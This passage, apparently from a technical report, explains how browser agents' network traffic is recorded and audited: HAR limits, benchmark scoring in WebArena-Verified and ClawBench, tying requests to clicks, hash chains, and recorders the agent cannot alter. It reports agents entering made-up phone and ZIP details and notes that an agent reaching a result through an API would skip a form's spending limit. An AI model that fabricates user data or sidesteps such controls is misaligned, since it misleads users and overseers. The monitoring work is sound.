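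Cloudflare's recording would probably survive a crash of the operator's computer, because the browser and the recorder run elsewhere. However, a recording can last at most two hours, so the end of a longer session would not be recorded. Cloudflare also deletes recordings after 30 days, so the recording of an expense filed on 1 December would be gone before an audit in January. The operator should download the HAR files soon after the session, using a script that retries after a 404 error, since Cloudflare may still be preparing the recording.

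A clean shutdown can also leave the log incomplete if it comes too early. Browser Use stops the browser as soon as the agent's run ends, unless the operator sets `keep_alive`. If the browser stopped before the connection returned in the mail session, the log would not include the request that sent the email.

### Response bodies over 2 MB

Before filing the lunch, the agent checks the company's existing expenses for a duplicate. The site returns all 6,500 of them as one JSON response, with about 400 bytes for each:

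6,500 × 400 bytes = 2.6 MB

By default, agent-browser embeds text bodies of up to 2 MB, enough for about 5,000 expenses, so this response would be too large to embed. The HAR file would show that the agent requested the list and the server answered with status 200. But if the lunch turned out to be a duplicate, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had overlooked the earlier claim or the server had never returned it.

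If the site instead returned 100 expenses at a time, each response would be only 40 KB, and the recorder would keep them all. The same setting can therefore be enough for one site but not another. Download sizes are also an unreliable guide because the HAR file stores decompressed text. A 2.6 MB list might take only 300 KB to download.

The default also excludes binary responses of any size. If the agent downloaded a 90 KB PDF of the restaurant's invoice, the recorder would omit the PDF but keep a much larger web page. The option `--content all` embeds every response body. It encodes binary ones as base64, which makes them a third larger. It doesn't capture the PDF that the agent uploaded, since CDP omits files from the multipart request bodies it reports.

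agent-browser records small replies more reliably. It collects text bodies while the browser still has them, so they remain available after the tab moves to another page. The 21-byte reply with the number EXP-2291 should therefore be in the file, whereas a manual export from Chrome could easily lose it.

### WebDriver BiDi

A recorder built on CDP works only with Chromium browsers. WebDriver BiDi is a W3C standard, still in development, that lets a program control different browsers with the same commands and receive events from them. Its network events include:

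- `network.beforeRequestSent`, when the browser is about to send a request.
- `network.responseStarted`, when the response headers have arrived.
- `network.responseCompleted`, when the whole response has arrived.
- `network.fetchError`, when a request fails.

Redirects are easier to follow in WebDriver BiDi than in CDP. If an invoice upload returned a 303 redirect to a staff portal, the two requests would still share a request ID, but the 303 response would have its own events, and the `redirectCount` field would be 0 for the upload and 1 for the portal page.

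The events don't contain bodies. To get them, the recorder sets up a data collector with `network.addDataCollector` before the agent starts and specifies the largest body to keep. It can then retrieve a body with `network.getData` and release the browser's copy with `network.disownData`. This is more explicit than CDP, where whether a body remains available can depend on which process displayed the page. But a 2.6 MB expense list would exceed a 2 MB limit here too.

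Firefox DevTools developers publish a tool that builds HAR files from these events, and its Selenium adapter subscribes to the right events automatically. The tool produces the HAR data when the program stops the recording, so a crash before then could lose the log, as with Playwright.

Firefox and Chromium browsers both implement BiDi's network events, while Safari has been slower to adopt the standard. Data collection was added later, so a browser version that supports the events may not supply bodies. The four events above also don't include messages on an open WebSocket, so an operator using Chromium would still need CDP for the shared document. BiDi is most useful to operators whose agents use Firefox or who want to compare the same task in several browsers.

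### Storage

Log sizes vary greatly between sites. The headers-only HAR files in *Software Testing at the Network Layer* came to about 175 MB for 108 page loads, an average of 1.6 MB each. Each load made 475 requests on average, so the logs took up roughly 3.4 KB per request. Site averages ranged from 6 to 2,684 requests per load. One page made between 421 and 1,123 requests per visit over three visits, probably because of advertising.

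At the average size, a session with 20 page loads would take up about 32 MB, and 1,000 such sessions a day would take up 32 GB. The pages averaged 5.7 MB each, so a HAR file with all bodies embedded would need at least 7.3 MB per load, or 146 GB a day for the same sessions. The real total would probably be higher, because decompressing text and encoding binary data in base64 both make the bodies larger.

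These are only rough estimates for agents, because *Software Testing at the Network Layer* covered public pages without a login, many of them full of advertising. An agent might instead spend an hour in one business application that loads a single page and then exchanges thousands of small messages. An operator can save space by compressing the files, or by keeping text bodies and dropping images and fonts. Dropping all bodies saves the most space but removes most of the evidence of what the agent submitted.

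### Recordings of the page

Some tools advertise session recording but don't record the network. Many of them use rrweb, an open-source library that saves a copy of the page's structure and then each change to it, along with mouse movements and scrolling. A player can rebuild the page from this data and replay the session like a video. *Browser Session Recording*, from the AI software agent platform OpenHands, recommends rrweb recordings for debugging and auditing.

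In the "Saved" example, an rrweb recording would show the click and the word "Saved" but none of the three requests. For the shared document, a recording could be better than a network log because it might show the line changing to "Finance decision: Do not Approve £4,200" as the colleague typed, even if an auditor couldn't decode the editor's messages. That depends on how the editor displays its text. According to Cloudflare, rrweb doesn't capture anything drawn on a canvas, which some editors use for the whole document, or the contents of embedded frames from other sites, such as a payment form.

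In the OpenHands example, the agent starts and stops the recording, following its instructions. The example code then checks for files and, if there are none, prints that the agent may not have completed the recording task. This is acceptable for a demonstration, but in an audit the operator's software should control the recorder, since an agent that misunderstood its instructions might also fail to record.

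Operators should also check whether a "recording" setting covers network traffic. In the hosted Browser Use service, recording is on by default for sessions started in the web interface and off by default for those started through the API. The service's announcement describes browser recording but doesn't mention network traffic.

Cloudflare provides both a replay and network data for the same session. The replay masks all input fields by default, so a viewer can't read a password that the agent typed. The documentation describes no masking for the network data, which includes request payloads, so the same password could be readable in the HAR file.

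## WebArena-Verified and ClawBench: judging agents from their network records

Benchmarks for browser agents need an automatic way to decide whether an agent did its task. WebArena-Verified and ClawBench both use network records for this. WebArena-Verified runs on copies of websites that the evaluator hosts, so the agent can safely submit anything, and a program checks the HAR file afterwards. ClawBench runs on live commercial websites, where a mistake could place a real order, so it captures the request that would complete the task and blocks it before it leaves the browser.

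### Scoring a run from two files

WebArena-Verified has 812 tasks on six self-hosted sites. *WebArena Verified*, by Gontier, Younis and colleagues, lists the sites as an online shop, the shop's administration site, the Reddit-like forum Postmill, the code-hosting site GitLab, and copies of Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. The tasks come from an older benchmark, WebArena, which judged agents by looking for elements on the page, searching the agents' answers for certain words and, in some cases, using an AI judge. ServiceNow, a business software company, released the revised version, which uses none of these methods.

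ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* explains that each run produces a HAR file and a short JSON response. In the response, the agent states whether it retrieved data, changed data or navigated to a page, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. The evaluator needs only these two files, so researchers who find a faulty check can correct it and rescore old runs without restarting the websites.

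According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check of the agent's response, but the number of network checks varies. Tasks that involve navigation or data changes typically have at least one, while retrieval tasks may have none. In Task 108, for example, the agent must report the monthly number of successful orders from January to May 2023. The published result contains only a comparison of the agent's five numbers with the reference answer, so an agent that had guessed them correctly would also have passed.

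### How the evaluator matches a request

The evaluator first converts the HAR entries into simpler events, each with an address, a referer (the page the request came from), a method, a status code and a type. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, it uses the headers `Sec-Fetch-Dest: document` and `Sec-Fetch-Mode: navigate` to identify requests that load a page. Among these, it classifies GET requests as navigations and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as mutations, meaning that they may change data. An event can also have the type "other".

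In the expense session, opening the form would be a navigation and uploading the invoice would be a mutation. The note is harder to classify because a script sent it with `fetch`. It would lack the two page-loading headers, so on a literal reading its type would be "other", even though it created an expense. ServiceNow's documentation isn't consistent about this, since an example in its *NetworkEventEvaluator* expects `X-Requested-With: XMLHttpRequest`, which marks a script's request, on an event of type "navigation". Anyone adapting the evaluator for another site should test how it classifies that site's requests.

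Each network check then specifies the event it expects:

| Part of the request | How the evaluator compares it |
|---|---|
| Address | Exactly by default; a task can specify only the beginning or a pattern |
| Query parameters | By name and value; a task can ignore some, such as session IDs, and can declare a type so that different ways of writing a date match |
| Body | By the name and text value of each field, with optional types |
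| Referer and other headers | Against the values in the task, if it specifies any |
| Method | GET unless the task specifies another |
| Status code | 200 unless the task specifies another |

The evaluator uses the URL and headers to find candidate events. By default, the last candidate must then meet the remaining conditions. This works well if an agent submits a form, gets an error, corrects the mistake and submits it again. But if the first submission succeeds and an accidental second one fails, the run fails. A task can instead accept any candidate that meets those conditions, but then an agent could enter the right delivery address, replace it with a wrong one, and still pass.

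The documentation describes no way to fail a run for making an extra request, so an agent could place the correct order, then delete a customer's account, and still pass. An auditor has to check unexpected requests too, because they may be the reason for the audit.

### A passing trace and two failing ones

Task 676 requires the agent to open the list of orders on the shop's administration site. Its network check expects this event:

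```json
{
  "url": "__shopping_admin__/sales/order/",
  "headers": { "referer": "__shopping_admin__/dashboard/" },
  "response_status": 200,
  "event_type": "navigation",
  "http_method": "GET"
}
```

The evaluator replaces `__shopping_admin__` with the address of its copy of the site. The first trace in the table is the passing example from ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, and the other two are invented.

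| Request | Referer | Status | Network check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /sales/order/` | `/dashboard/` | 200 | Passes |
| `GET /sales/invoice/` | `/dashboard/` | 200 | Fails, because no event has the expected address |
| `GET /sales/order/` | None | 200 | Fails, because the referer is missing |

In the second trace, the agent opened the list of invoices by mistake. It might still report success, and its response could pass the response check. In a similar example from ServiceNow's documentation, the response check passes but the network check fails with the message "No network events matched criteria". The overall score is 0 because a run passes only if every check does.

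The agent in the third trace opened the right page by entering its address directly, so the browser sent no Referer header. Failing the agent for this would make sense if the task were to reach the orders through the dashboard. If the user only wanted to see the orders, the check would reject an agent that had done what was asked.

### What the audit changed

ServiceNow's researchers reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks. According to the abstract of *WebArena Verified*, they repaired checks that didn't match their tasks and clarified ambiguous instructions. On the one baseline agent they evaluated, the changes reduced false negatives (correct runs that the benchmark had marked as failures) by about 11%.

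Some of the repairs concern the agent's answer. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that tasks now specify the format of the data to return, so a program can compare it exactly. In task 108, the evaluator converts "Jan" and "March" to full month names in lower case before comparing them. The audit also addressed false positives, such as runs where the task asked for data and the agent only opened the page containing it. The original WebArena could pass these runs, but the new version fails them because the agent would have reported navigating instead of retrieving.

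The paper also introduced a harder subset of 137 tasks, which cut the cost of evaluation by 83%. The hard subset in the current release has 258 tasks, so a score on "WebArena-Verified Hard" is ambiguous without the version. Each result file includes the version number and cryptographic hashes of the evaluator's code and the task data, which identify the rules behind the score. The published examples don't include a hash of the HAR file, so they don't identify the recording that was scored.

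The paper's abstract and the released software seem to differ on whether backend state, meaning the data stored on the server, is verified. The abstract lists this verification among the improvements for tasks that change something, but the documentation describes only the response check and the network check, neither of which queries the server after the run. With the released version, an agent that posts to the forum appears to pass if the right request received the right status code and the agent reported success.

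ServiceNow acknowledges that the network check can't verify how a page looked, whether certain text appeared on it, what state its scripts were in, or what content loaded after the page first appeared. A HAR file often contains that later content, so the last limit comes from the simplified events rather than the recording.

### Agents that get the same result without the expected request

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious version of the referer problem. To stop instructions hidden in a web page from adding actions to the agent's plan, their agent, Baya, writes a complete Python program from the user's request before it has any content from the live website. The program calls functions that the researchers prepared for each site, and most of these functions use the site's API.

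If the task is to create a post on the forum, WebArena-Verified may check for a particular form submission, a POST request that the server answers with a 302 redirect. Baya can create the same post through a different address, with a different method or body. Some of its functions use a browser internally, but not the one that the benchmark records. Chow and colleagues conclude that the validator is incompatible with Baya even though the task isn't.

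They replaced the network check with checks of the outcome:

- If a task changed something, they inspected the resulting state of the website.
- If it asked for information, they compared the agent's answer with the correct one.
- If the original WebArena had judged it by the final address, they opened the page themselves and found information that appeared only there. The agent had to return that information.

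The browser agents in the comparison could pass under these rules or, if their recording contained the right network event, under WebArena-Verified's own. This additional way to pass makes the scoring change unlikely to explain Baya's lead. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 81.9% of 581 tasks. An agent that chose its actions one at a time completed 59.0% with access to both the browser and the APIs, and 52.3% with the browser alone. These scores aren't comparable with results from the standard WebArena-Verified evaluator.

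Chow and colleagues also found problems that remained after the audit. They removed 42 of 623 single-site tasks as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. One example is a task to draft a message without submitting it. A network check might have no request to inspect, because a page can keep a draft in the browser and send nothing.

Whether the missing request matters depends on why someone is checking. A user who wants a post on the forum probably doesn't care how it got there. But a company might require its agent to use the expense form because the form displays a spending limit and asks for confirmation. An agent that created the same expense through an API would skip both, and a check of the outcome alone wouldn't reveal this. The saved flows in agent-browser raise the same problem because they can send requests outside the browser.

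### ClawBench's final-request interception

Outcome checks require access to the website's data, which an evaluator doesn't have on Uber Eats or Indeed. *ClawBench*, released in April 2026, has 153 tasks on 144 live websites and judges agents partly from the request that would have completed each task.

A person does the task in the same recording environment the agents will use. An annotator then identifies the request that would commit the result and records its address pattern, method and the fields its body must contain. For a task to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, the request is a POST to an address ending in `scheduling-attempts`, with four 60-minute options. Some patterns cover several addresses. The one for a job application on Indeed matches any of three, according to the task data on Hugging Face.

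While the agent works, a monitoring program uses CDP's Fetch domain, which can pause a request before the browser sends it. Page loads, searches and analytics requests continue normally. When a request matches the pattern, the program saves the body and blocks the request. According to the *ClawBench* README, it also stops the agent and the recording.

The record has five layers: a video of the session, a screenshot for each action, the HTTP requests, the agent's messages, and low-level browser events such as clicks and keystrokes. An AI judge compares all five with the recording of a person doing the same task. The agent may take a different route, as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

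Interception works only if blocking one request is enough to prevent the harm. The researchers therefore excluded workflows with several irreversible steps, account changes they couldn't control, and payments or subscriptions without a safe point to intervene. The shared document from the earlier example would also be unsuitable, because every message changes it. They excluded tasks that only look up information, since the benchmark is about submitting things. They also left out tasks that required a phone code or a government ID check, and sites that were unavailable or restricted to certain countries. Because workflows with several irreversible steps are excluded, a high score is weak evidence of how an agent behaves in long workflows with many small commitments.

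### How reliable the interception is

In the human runs, the system blocked the annotated request 100% of the time and never blocked a navigation request by mistake. This is good evidence that the mechanism works on the path the annotators expected. However, the paper's appendix limits the 100% figure to annotated requests that the human runs reached.

According to the README, for tasks that would need a valid payment card, ClawBench uses a URL pattern that never matches, and the session continues until the time limit. The README's main example, ordering a Pad Thai on Uber Eats, has such a pattern. The interceptor can't stop the purchase in these cases, so the lack of a working card would have to prevent it.

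Agents can also trigger the interceptor too early. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the shop Soko Glam. It put both in the cart and began filling in the checkout form. The page then sent a preliminary request with an empty street address, city and phone number, and this request matched the interceptor's pattern for the final request. The judge correctly failed the run because the agent had not placed the order.

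The researchers present this case as an agent that stopped before the last step. But the recording ends while the agent is typing the street address, and according to the README, a match stops the agent. The early match may therefore have ended the run. The captured request can't show whether it did, but the time of the interception and the recorded reason for stopping could.

Only 111 of the 1,224 agent runs triggered the interceptor, but the published success rates correspond to 215 passing runs. At least 104 of these, nearly half, must have passed without a captured final request. The judge's instructions allow this in some cases, such as when the agent finishes every step before a phone verification that it can't complete. Without that request, the judge had to rely on other evidence, such as screenshots and earlier requests.

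### Checking the contents

A captured request body can reveal errors that don't appear in a screenshot or the agent's own messages. In a DoorDash run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded that both items in its cart were correct and continued to checkout. The resulting request failed ClawBench's check because it lacked the required `cartId` field.

The request body can also look complete but contain false information. In a run on the charity site Make-A-Wish, the agent submitted a phone number that appeared nowhere in the user's data. The judge detected this but passed the run anyway. In another passing run, Qwen 3.5 needed a US ZIP code to get insurance quotes for a user in Toronto, so it entered 10001, a New York code. An auditor could find either error only by comparing the request with what the user had told the agent.

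The researchers compared the AI judge's verdicts with a human reviewer's on all 153 tasks for two models:

| Model | Passed by the judge | Passed by the reviewer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.33% (51 runs) | 34.64% (53 runs) | 93.46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.54% (10 runs) | 8.50% (13 runs) | 84.97% |

The agreement for GPT-5.4 is much weaker than it looks. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so if the published figures are right, they passed no runs in common. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the reviewer 91.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same calculation gives 47 runs that both passed, so the judge was useful there. The judge was itself Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is a reason for caution, although its pass rate for that model was slightly lower than the reviewer's.

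ClawBench's newer scoring separates the address from the contents. The project's *ClawBench* leaderboard page describes two stages. A program first checks whether the final request matches the task's address, method and required fields. An AI judge then decides whether the body fulfils the instruction. The README lists results from May 2026 for a second set of 130 tasks, judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro:

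| Model | Right kind of request | Contents accepted, lenient rule | Contents accepted, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |

The lenient rule accepts a request body unless it contradicts the instruction, while the strict rule also rejects ambiguous bodies. For Claude Opus 4.7, 71 runs reached the right kind of request, 58 passed the lenient rule and 32 passed the strict one. The 26 runs that passed only the lenient rule suggest that a final request often doesn't contain enough to confirm the whole task. For instance, a checkout request might identify a cart by number, while the products and quantities are in requests the browser sent several minutes earlier. An auditor should therefore keep the whole log, even after finding the request that completed the task.

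The harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, can affect the score as much as the model does. In the original April 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 33.3%, with the OpenClaw harness. With the Hermes harness, it later reached 56.9% on the same 153 tasks, and GPT-5.4 rose from 6.5% to 25.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in that later comparison, 61.4%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do at the end of 2026.

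### The request, the response and the resulting state

ClawBench captures a request but blocks it, so no response exists. Even if the body is perfect, nobody can tell whether the shop would have accepted it, or refused because the product had sold out. WebArena-Verified lets the request through and has the server's status code. Chow and colleagues went further and checked the website itself. For the restaurant expense, the same three kinds of evidence would be:

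| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The request with the amount 184.5 | The browser prepared a claim for that amount | The server might never have received it, or might have refused it |
| The response with status 201 and the number EXP-2291 | The server accepted the claim | A later check for duplicates might have cancelled it |
| EXP-2291 in the company's records the next day | The claim exists, with the values in the record | A colleague might have created or changed it |

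A status code alone doesn't reliably show whether a form submission succeeded. Many web applications answer a successful submission with a redirect, but they may also redirect a user whose login has expired. Others respond to a failed submission with status 200, the same form and an error message. An evaluator that required a 200 for every submission could pass failed submissions and reject successful ones. An auditor also needs to check where the response redirected the browser or what its body contained, and to know how the site normally reports success.

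The most direct way to check the final state is to read the record from the server after the session, preferably with a separate login. For the expense, the operator would look up EXP-2291, compare its amount, date and note with the user's instructions, and search for a second claim with the same details. The result can depend on when the operator checks, because a system that processes claims overnight could list a claim as accepted and then reject it by morning.

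Reading the record is weaker evidence of who created it. Chow and colleagues could attribute changes to their agents because they ran isolated copies of the websites and reset them. A company's expense system has many users, so the operator would also need the agent's request or the server's log to show that the agent submitted the claim.

Sometimes the HAR file already contains a limited check of the state. In the "Saved" example, the browser fetched the account details again after submitting the new phone number. If the second response contains the new number, it is better evidence of the change than the first response's status code, although it shows the value only at that moment.

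## Linking a request to the agent's action and detecting changes to the log

A company tells its agent to order 12 toner cartridges, and the supplier delivers 120. The agent clicked "Place order" at 14:00:00.000, and the browser sent three POST requests in the next 200 ms. An auditor has to work out which of them the click caused, and whether anyone has changed the log since. The CDP events contain this evidence (invented):

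| | Analytics ping | Autosave | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time after the click | 35 ms | 60 ms | 180 ms |
| Address | `metrics.example/collect` | `shop.example/api/drafts/19` | `shop.example/api/orders` |
| Frame | Main page | Main page | Main page |
| Initiator type | `script` | `script` | `script` |
| First function in the chain | `onOrderClick` | `startAutosave` | `onOrderClick` |
| `hasUserGesture` | `true` | `true` | `true` |

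The click caused the ping and the order, while a timer that runs every 30 seconds caused the autosave. Apart from the addresses, only the row with the function names indicates what caused each request.

Closeness in time would mislead the auditor here, because the ping is nearest to the click. A search limited to 100 ms would find the ping and the autosave but miss the order, which the page sent only after checking the form. Repetition is a better clue. If the log has the same autosave at 13:59:00.060 and 13:59:30.060, a timer is the likely cause. But many sites instead save a few seconds after the last keystroke, so their autosaves follow the agent's typing at irregular intervals.

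The autosave is still useful evidence. If its body contains the quantity 120, the form already had the wrong number before the page sent the order, so a fault in the ordering script is less likely.

The auditor can use the `frameId` and `loaderId` fields to rule out requests from another tab or an embedded advertisement, but here all three requests have the same values. The fields can also be misleading, because if the supplier's payment form were in an embedded frame, the order could have a different frame ID from the button the agent clicked. In Chrome's HAR file, the auditor has only `pageref`, which links an entry to a page load. On a site that loads one page and then runs for an hour, every entry can have the same `pageref`.

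### The script stack

The initiator's stack is the chain of functions behind a request. According to Chromium's definition file, the stack requires CDP's Debugger domain, so a recorder that sends only `Network.enable` may not receive it. Stuetzel (2017) compared the events for one image in a custom recorder and in DevTools (*initiator incorrect in Network.requestWillBeSent*). The custom recorder received the initiator type `other`, while DevTools received `script` and the names of two functions.

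A Playwright user with a similar problem solved it by sending `Debugger.enable` and then `Debugger.setAsyncCallStackDepth` with a depth of 32, according to Lightrun's *[BUG] initiators missing from Chrome Debug Protocol messages*, a copy of the discussion. The second command matters because scripts often wait for something before they send a request, and CDP puts the functions called before the wait in a nested `parent` field. In Stuetzel's example, the main list was empty and both names were in `parent`, so a program that read only the main list would have found nothing. Turning on the Debugger domain also allows a `debugger` statement in a page's script to pause the page, which the recorder can prevent with `Debugger.setSkipAllPauses`.

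The auditor has to follow the call stack back to its beginning because many sites send all their requests through one shared function, so the last function called could be the same for the autosave and the order. Even a complete stack can lead to the wrong cause. If the page put the order in a queue and a timer emptied it, the stack would lead to the timer instead of the click.

The stack also can't distinguish the order from the ping, because the click caused both. Only the requests' addresses and bodies show which one carried out the agent's task.

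Performance traces, a separate kind of recording, often link requests to the wrong initiator, according to a comment in Chromium's code for them. For instance, an image that a script added can appear to come from the main document. DevTools corrects this using the stack, but if the browser requested the same script address several times, it uses the latest earlier request, which the comment calls "an educated guess".

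Browsers other than Chrome may provide less information about what initiated a request. Mozilla's *Add stacktrace to "network.Initiator" type* explains that Firefox's developers planned to start by reporting only the initiator's type, because the stack is in a different process. Burg (2026) reported in *Web Inspector* that WebKit, Safari's engine, always gives the type as `other` in one configuration that isolates sites from each other.

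### The user-gesture flag

`hasUserGesture` probably shows only that someone had recently interacted with the page, not that the interaction caused the request. According to Chrome for Developers' *Making user activation consistent across APIs*, Chrome stores this state for each window and doesn't track which code a particular click started. Eric (2020), in *browser basics user gestures*, says a click counts for five seconds, a figure last verified in June 2025. The older Chrome for Developers description gives about a second. Either period is long enough to include the autosave.

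With a five-second period and an autosave every 30 seconds, a click at a random moment has a 1 in 6 chance (5 ÷ 30) of being followed by an autosave with the flag set.

The flag can also be false for a request that a click did cause. MDN's *Transient activation* says that some browser functions, including `window.open()`, use up the activation. If the page opened a payment window before sending the order, the order might lack the flag. *Improve ResourceRequestInfo::HasUserGesture API docs*, an old change to Chromium's documentation by jochen, says that the first request in a new window lacks the browser's user-gesture flag even if a gesture opened the window. The flag may also be false if an agent presses the button by running a script in the page instead of simulating the mouse.

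### Aligning the action log with the network log

Even if the action log shows that the agent only clicked "Place order" during a given period, the click may not have reached that button, because the page might have moved while the agent was choosing where to click. Automation software may also wait for a button to become clickable, so the log should record when the software issued each command and when the command finished.

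The auditor then has to compare the two logs' times. CDP's monotonic `timestamp` is best for ordering browser events, because wall-clock time can jump. Mozilla's *Feature request*, which discusses event times in browser extensions, warns that the user or the operating system may adjust the clock. If the computer set its clock back 300 ms between the ping and the order, the order's UTC time would be 13:59:59.880, which is 120 ms before the click, and an auditor might rule out the order as a result of that click.

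Chrome's HAR file would contain this mistake. Chromium pairs the two clocks once for each request and calculates the request's later times from that pair, so the times within an entry are consistent but two entries can be in the wrong order. With the original events, the auditor can subtract `timestamp` from `wallTime` for each request. The difference should stay nearly constant, so a sudden drop of 0.3 seconds would reveal the correction.

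If the agent software and the browser run on different computers, the auditor also needs the difference between their clocks. The agent software can measure it by asking the browser for the time, for example by running `Date.now()` in the page:

- The agent software sends the command at 13:59:30.000 and receives the answer at 13:59:30.080, both on its own clock.
- The browser's answer is 13:59:31.240.
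- The midpoint on the agent software's clock is 13:59:30.040, so the browser's clock is 1.200 seconds ahead.
- The browser could have read its clock at any moment in those 80 ms, so the error is at most 40 ms either way.

If the action log has the click command at 13:59:58.800, the matching browser time is 14:00:00.000, give or take 40 ms. The ping at 35 ms might therefore have come before the command. The command could also have taken up to 80 ms to reach the browser if the connection was no slower than before, so the autosave might have come before the click too. The order, at 180 ms, came after the click. Repeating the measurement at the end of the session would show whether the clocks had drifted apart.

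### WebREC

CDP gives the call stack at the moment a page sends a request, while WebREC, a modified version of Chromium, records what the page's scripts did throughout a visit. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents WebREC as a tool for research on website security and privacy. WebREC collects network data through CDP and extends PageGraph, which is built into the part of Chromium that displays pages and connects scripts to browser functions.

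WebREC saves each visit as a `.web` bundle with three files: a screenshot from the end of the visit, a HAR file, and a graph of the page's behaviour. The graph links each action to whatever performed it and whatever it affected. It includes changes to the page, event listeners (functions that run after an event such as a click), and scripts' calls to browser functions with their arguments and results. A HAR file has none of this information except where Chrome's `_initiator` field includes a stack. For the toner order, an auditor could look in the graph for the script that sent the request, the script that registered the listener on the button, and whatever loaded those scripts.

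To demonstrate attribution, Hantke and colleagues traced the causes of 12,564 requests to Google Tag Manager, a service that websites use to load analytics and advertising scripts. Scripts from Google Tag Manager had added the script elements that triggered 5,130 of the requests, and the websites' own scripts had added those that triggered 4,342. Scripts from hundreds of other companies caused some of the rest.

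This detail is useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because the researchers had no independent list of the correct causes. Their comparison HAR files also came from a proxy, a program between the browser and the internet that can't observe scripts inside a page. The result therefore doesn't show that WebREC attributes requests better than Chrome's own `_initiator` field.

The researchers did measure errors in other tasks. In one experiment, they counted scripts' calls to selected browser functions on 8,150 popular websites. Code injected into the pages provided the baseline. The researchers then replayed the same visits from HAR files and from WARC files, a format used by web archives, and counted again:

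| Method | Counts that matched the baseline | Average difference per site |
|---|---|---|
| WebREC's graph | 93% | 0.7% |
| Replayed HAR file | 54% | 13.9% |
| Replayed WARC file | 54% | 13.3% |

Replays often made fewer calls because no live server responded. In one case, an advertisement that had loaded normally during the visit appeared as a static logo in the replay. An auditor who reopened the toner session from its HAR file could also see a page that behaved differently from the one the agent used, though the file would still accurately list the original requests.

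In another experiment, Hantke and colleagues found a serious error in SMURF, an existing research tool that looks for scripts that add a certain kind of event handler to a page. The original version reported such handlers on 6,188 websites. After they corrected it with its developers, it reported 1,644. One of the bugs confused two ways of attaching a handler, only one of which was relevant. Recording inside the browser can have bugs too. WebREC found handlers on only 1,515 websites, partly because PageGraph missed those inside SVG graphics.

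WebREC's graph covers only activity on the page, so it would have missed the email that left through a service worker. The experiments measured page visits rather than agents doing tasks, and they did not test whether the graph could trace activity back to a button click. According to the appendix by Hantke and colleagues, the public version needs Brave Nightly, a test version of the Brave browser, so an operator would have to change the agent's browser. The graph adds a modest amount of storage, averaging 1.5 MB per page.

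### A hash chain over the log

Suppose someone edits the HAR file to hide the mistake. The order's original body, `{"item":"TN-40","qty":120}`, is 26 bytes long. Deleting the zero leaves 25 bytes, but `bodySize` and the `Content-Length` header are still 26, and the autosave still contains 120. An auditor could notice these differences, but a careful editor would change all of these values to match, and Chromium's exporter doesn't add a hash or signature that would reveal the edit.

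A recorder can protect the log with a hash chain. Each time it finishes an entry, it computes a cryptographic hash of the previous hash followed by the new entry:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + entry)

The table shows the last three entries of the toner session. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters (a real SHA-256 hash has 64). The hash just before these entries is `5e20`.

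| Entry | Input | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosave | `5e20` + entry | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| Order | Previous hash + entry | `90ab` | `3f52` |
| Confirmation page | Previous hash + entry | `d2f6` | `58c0` |

The confirmation page's entry is unchanged, but its hash is different because it depends on the order entry's hash. An auditor who has the original final hash, `d2f6`, can recalculate the chain from the file and see that something has changed. An auditor who has the original hash of every entry can also see that the first difference is at the order entry. Deleting, inserting or rearranging entries would also change the final hash.

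Hashes stored only in the HAR file are weak evidence that the log is unchanged, because calculating them needs no secret and whoever edits the order can recalculate them. An editor could also remove the last two entries and leave a valid chain ending at `7c1e`. To make both changes detectable, the recorder can send its latest hash to another organisation every minute. Someone who later took over the recorder could then rewrite at most the last minute of entries without contradicting a hash the other organisation already had.

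Another option is a digital signature, in which the recorder signs the final hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that someone with the private key signed that hash. If the private key is on the same computer as the agent software, anyone who controls the computer can sign a false log.

The recorder should hash the exact bytes it saves, because opening a HAR file in another program and saving it again can change the spacing and therefore the hash. An operator who removes passwords or cookies should keep the original under restricted access and give the redacted copy its own hash. Hashing raw CDP events as they arrive is also better than waiting for complete entries, since a request may stay unfinished for minutes.

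None of these methods can show that the log was complete or correct to begin with. If the recorder discarded the entry for the order before computing the hash, or never attached to the service worker that sent a request, the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the recorder assigns the numbers.

### Recorders outside the agent's control

To detect an omission, the auditor needs a second record from a system that the agent software can't change:

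| Record | Could the agent software change it? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder inside the agent software | Yes | Anything the software fails to save |
| Separate CDP recorder on the same computer | Yes, if the agent can run commands or edit files there | Targets it didn't attach to |
| Hosted browser provider's recording | Probably not, unless the agent has access to the provider account | Requests sent outside the browser |
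| Company proxy on another computer | No, if the agent has no access to it | The click, the script stack and responses from the browser's cache |
| Supplier's server log | No | The click and requests to other companies |

A separate recorder needs at least its own user account, and preferably its own computer. The agent should not have permission to stop the recorder, edit its files or use its signing key. A proxy can read encrypted requests only if the browser and any scripts the agent runs trust its certificate.

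Hantke and colleagues' third experiment tested how closely WebREC's graph agreed with the proxy's HAR files for 8,544 websites. They prevented the websites from installing service workers. Before the comparison, they also removed requests that the graph doesn't cover, including 449,511 that Chromium itself made, for example to check for updates. These made up more than a third of all requests in the proxy's files, and an auditor would be wrong to attribute them to the agent.

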